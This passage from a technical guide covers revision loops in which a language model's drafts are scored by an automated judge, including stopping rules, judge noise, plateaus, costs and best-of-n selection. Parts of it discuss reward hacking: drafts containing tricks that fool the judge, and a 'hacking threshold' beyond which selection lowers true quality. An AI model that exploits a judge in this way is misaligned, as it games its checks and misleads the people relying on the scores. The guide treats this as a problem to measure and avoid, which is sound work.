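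Requiring a new version to beat the previous best by 0.3 raises the chance of stopping after two useless rounds to 63%, or 87% with four readings per version. But if every revision improves the draft by 0.1, the same margin raises the chance of stopping after two rounds from 20% to 48%. Extra readings don't help here, because the two gains total only 0.2, which is less than the margin. The builder has to accept a smaller margin or allow more rounds.

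### Choosing among the saved versions

If six versions are equally good and their scores have noise of 0.3, the highest score will be about 0.38 above the true quality on average. With 11 versions, it will be about 0.48 above. Averaging four scores for each version halves both figures.

The remedy is to score the finalist again. If six versions all have a true score of 6.5, the highest score will typically be about 6.9, but a new score for that version will average 6.5. The pipeline should report only the new score, because averaging it with the original would bring back part of the overstatement.

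A lucky score can also stop the loop too early, because later versions have to beat it. Suppose version 2 should score 6.5 but gets 7.0. If version 3 should score 6.7 and does, the pipeline records a round without improvement, even though version 3 is better. Scoring the current best version again alongside each new one prevents this but requires one extra judge call per round.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps repeating a measurement only where the result is still uncertain. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned readings each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the readings across nine test settings without changing the overall conclusions. A builder can apply the same idea to a revision loop by rescoring only the versions within about 0.6 points of the highest-scoring version.

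If several versions remain close, the pipeline can compare them in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. If there is still no clear winner, the earliest is a reasonable choice, because length and unsupported detail can build up over successive revisions, as in the rice advice.

Different versions may score best on different criteria. The scientists' scores for the rice advice peaked at round 3 for credibility, but at rounds 7 and 8 for attention to costs. The builder should decide how much each criterion matters before seeing the scores.

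For a novel, each saved version should also include its facts file, outline and chapter summaries. Otherwise, restoring the text from round 4 could leave it with the summaries from round 7. Combining the best version of each chapter is risky because chapter 3 from one round may contradict chapter 9 from another. The pipeline would have to repeat its continuity checks on the combined book.

### Three causes of a plateau

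Scores can level off because the draft has stopped improving, because the judge can't detect further improvement, or because each revision creates about as many faults as it removes. These causes look the same in the scores but need different remedies.

A text usually stops changing once the generator can no longer add anything to it. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a language model revises a text repeatedly, the changes are large at first and then shrink to small fluctuations. It recommends stopping when the changes stay below a threshold for several rounds. However, a stable text can still be bad. *TASR* (2026), a stopping rule for systems that search for answers, requires a minimum confidence as well as a stable answer, because in about 3% of cases the model repeated a wrong answer before it had found the passage with the right one.

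To test whether the generator has reached its limit, the builder can give the draft to a stronger model or give the same model new information. If people prefer the result, the draft still had room to improve, but the original setup had reached its limit. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest adding new data once the advice reaches its peak. For a novel, this might be a new brief from a reader who has found a weakness in the plot.

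A judge can miss improvement because its scores are already near the top of the scale or because the rubric doesn't cover what has changed. It can also miss decline. In the essay experiment, the judge's scores stayed high while human scores fell. To test the judge, a person can edit a version from the plateau and have blind readers confirm that the edit is better. The judge then scores both versions several times. If its scores don't reliably differ between the two, the plateau is weak evidence that the draft's quality has levelled off. Blind readers can also compare an early and a late version from the plateau. If they clearly prefer one, the judge has missed a real change.

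*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of fixes that create new faults. Its pipeline writes school test questions and uses an automated evaluator's verdicts to improve its instructions. A fill-in-the-blank question needs a complete list of acceptable answers, but a list that is too long accepts wrong answers and one that is too short rejects right ones.

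As the instructions grew from about 15 rules to 42, the pass rate for questions went from 89% to 92.7%, then 91% and 93.2%. The drop could be noise, since re-evaluating the same batch moved its pass rate by 1.8 points on average. Fault counts are more informative. Stricter rules reduced the number of questions with too many accepted answers from eight to three, but the number with missing answers rose from two to four. Chen and colleagues describe the combined total as roughly constant, though it fell from ten to seven. Only about 10 to 12 questions failed in each round, which is too few to establish either trend.

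The other causes probably contributed too. With the same final rules, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 96.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.2%, so the generator accounted for part of the limit. In a separate check of 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, the pipeline's evaluator accepted 96%, while GPT-5.1 accepted 87% and another Gemini 3.1 Pro judge accepted 67%. The most common reason these two judges gave for rejecting questions the evaluator had passed was that acceptable answers were missing. If they were right, the evaluator was failing to catch some of the faults that the loop needed to fix.

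To test for this exchange of faults, a pipeline can give every fault an identifier and record how many each round removes and adds. Suppose a round fixes five contradictions in a novel and creates four. The net gain of one may be too small to distinguish from noise in the score, but anyone reading the log can see that the repairs need attention. Another sign of the exchange is that the text keeps changing substantially while its score stays flat.

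A loop that often creates new faults also needs a rule for rejecting revisions. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) tested models that translate mathematics into a language a proof checker can read. Two specialised models revised their work using the checker's error messages, with no rule for accepting or rejecting each new version, and their scores went up and down without clear improvement.

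The conversation history may be causing the plateau. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept refining its own attempts, whereas a majority vote among separate attempts became more accurate as more attempts were added. This model was among the most affected by earlier errors. After a plateau, it is therefore worth restarting from the best saved version in a new conversation, or writing a new draft from the plan.

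### Is another round worth its cost?

A builder can also base the stopping rule on cost. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, analyse a loop that always keeps the better of the old and new versions. Let *x* be the best score so far, *y* the next version's score, *c* the cost of a round and β the value of one point. A round is worthwhile if

β × E[max(*y* − *x*, 0)] > *c*

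For example, if a round costs $2 and the builder values a point at $10, another round is worth running only if its expected gain exceeds 0.2 points. Hammar and colleagues prove that when the expected gain shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold that stays the same from round to round.

Hammar and colleagues tested their policy on three small models that revised programs to run faster and use less memory. A program that failed its tests scored zero. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily. They estimated the policy's thresholds from 50 tasks, then used another 50 to compare the policy with limits of one to six rounds and with an earlier adaptive rule. Their policy gave the best balance of quality and cost in every setting they tried.

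The method is harder to apply to a judge's scores. Suppose revisions are no better than the current best on average, but their quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected gain is still 0.12, because the loop discards the worse versions. If the variation is only noise in the judge, the score is still expected to rise by 0.12, but the draft doesn't improve. The builder therefore needs to measure the judge's noise first and subtract its variance from the variance of the scores.

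The money might also be better spent on a different generator. In *GameAnything*, Qwen3.8-Flash reached 50.0 points with refinement for $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 without refinement for $0.26. But after three rounds of refinement, DeepSeek reached 59.1 for $1.72, about the same as a single attempt by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 59.2 for $1.84.

### Separate drafts instead of more revisions

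In *best-of-n sampling*, the generator writes *n* separate drafts from the same instructions, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score. Mistakes in one draft don't carry over to the others, but the generator also can't use feedback on one draft to improve the next.

This kind of selection can change the output only by a limited amount. To see why, rank all the drafts that the generator might write by their scores, and let *u* be the share that score lower than a given draft. An ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* has the probability density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, because the other *n* − 1 drafts all have to score lower. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

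∫₀¹ *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms. When drafts can have equal scores, this is an upper bound, which Beirami and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). It is 0.19 for two drafts, 1.20 for eight, 3.17 for 64 and 5.91 for 1,000.

Choosing the best of *n* drafts also can't make any draft more than *n* times as likely as before. If one draft in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge, the best of eight will contain it at most 0.8% of the time. A revision loop has no such limit, because each round starts from what the previous one selected. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because, as Wahi points out, it can be enough to favour a trick that was already common.

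Two recent methods use scores as they come in to decide how many drafts to write. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new draft as having an unknown reward and requiring computation to generate. On two sets of prompts, its rule matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer drafts. *BEACON* (2025) stops early when the scores are similar and continues when they vary. Both methods save computation, but they optimize for the judge's score, and a noisy judge could give equally good drafts scores that vary enough to prompt more drafts.

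*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines how many drafts, *n*, to compare before selection starts to do harm. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, expected quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the best value of *n* the *hacking threshold*.

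*Soft best-of-n* is a gentler form of selection that chooses draft *i* with a probability proportional to exp(λ*s*ᵢ). A λ of zero makes every draft equally likely, while a very large λ nearly always picks the highest score. For drafts that score 7.0, 6.8 and 6.0, a λ of 2 gives probabilities of about 55%, 37% and 7%. In *best-of-Poisson*, the program instead draws the number of drafts at random around a chosen average. This gives almost the best possible balance between a high score and a small divergence, with only one setting to adjust.

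In one experiment, the scores were accurate except for the top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% better quality than always taking the highest score. In a second experiment, small models learned to imitate the preferences of a larger scoring model. With some of them, quality showed the same rise and fall, and limiting *n* or λ avoided the decline. When a small model's scores always disagreed with the larger model's, the best policy was not to select. These were old, small models, and quality was measured by another model's score, not by human opinion.

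HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' program for finding the threshold, needs examples with both the judge's score and the true quality, so it can't be used without some trusted assessment. A builder can do a simple version of the calculation by hand. Suppose the judge ranks four drafts of a chapter from worst to best, and people score them 4, 6, 7 and 6 in that order. For each *n*, the builder takes every group of *n* drafts, finds the judge's favourite in each group, and averages the human scores of these favourites.

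| Drafts compared | Average human score of the judge's choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 6.33 |
| 3 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.00 |

In this example, choosing between two drafts works best. But four drafts of one chapter are far too few to set *n*, so the builder would first repeat the calculation for many chapters and average the results.
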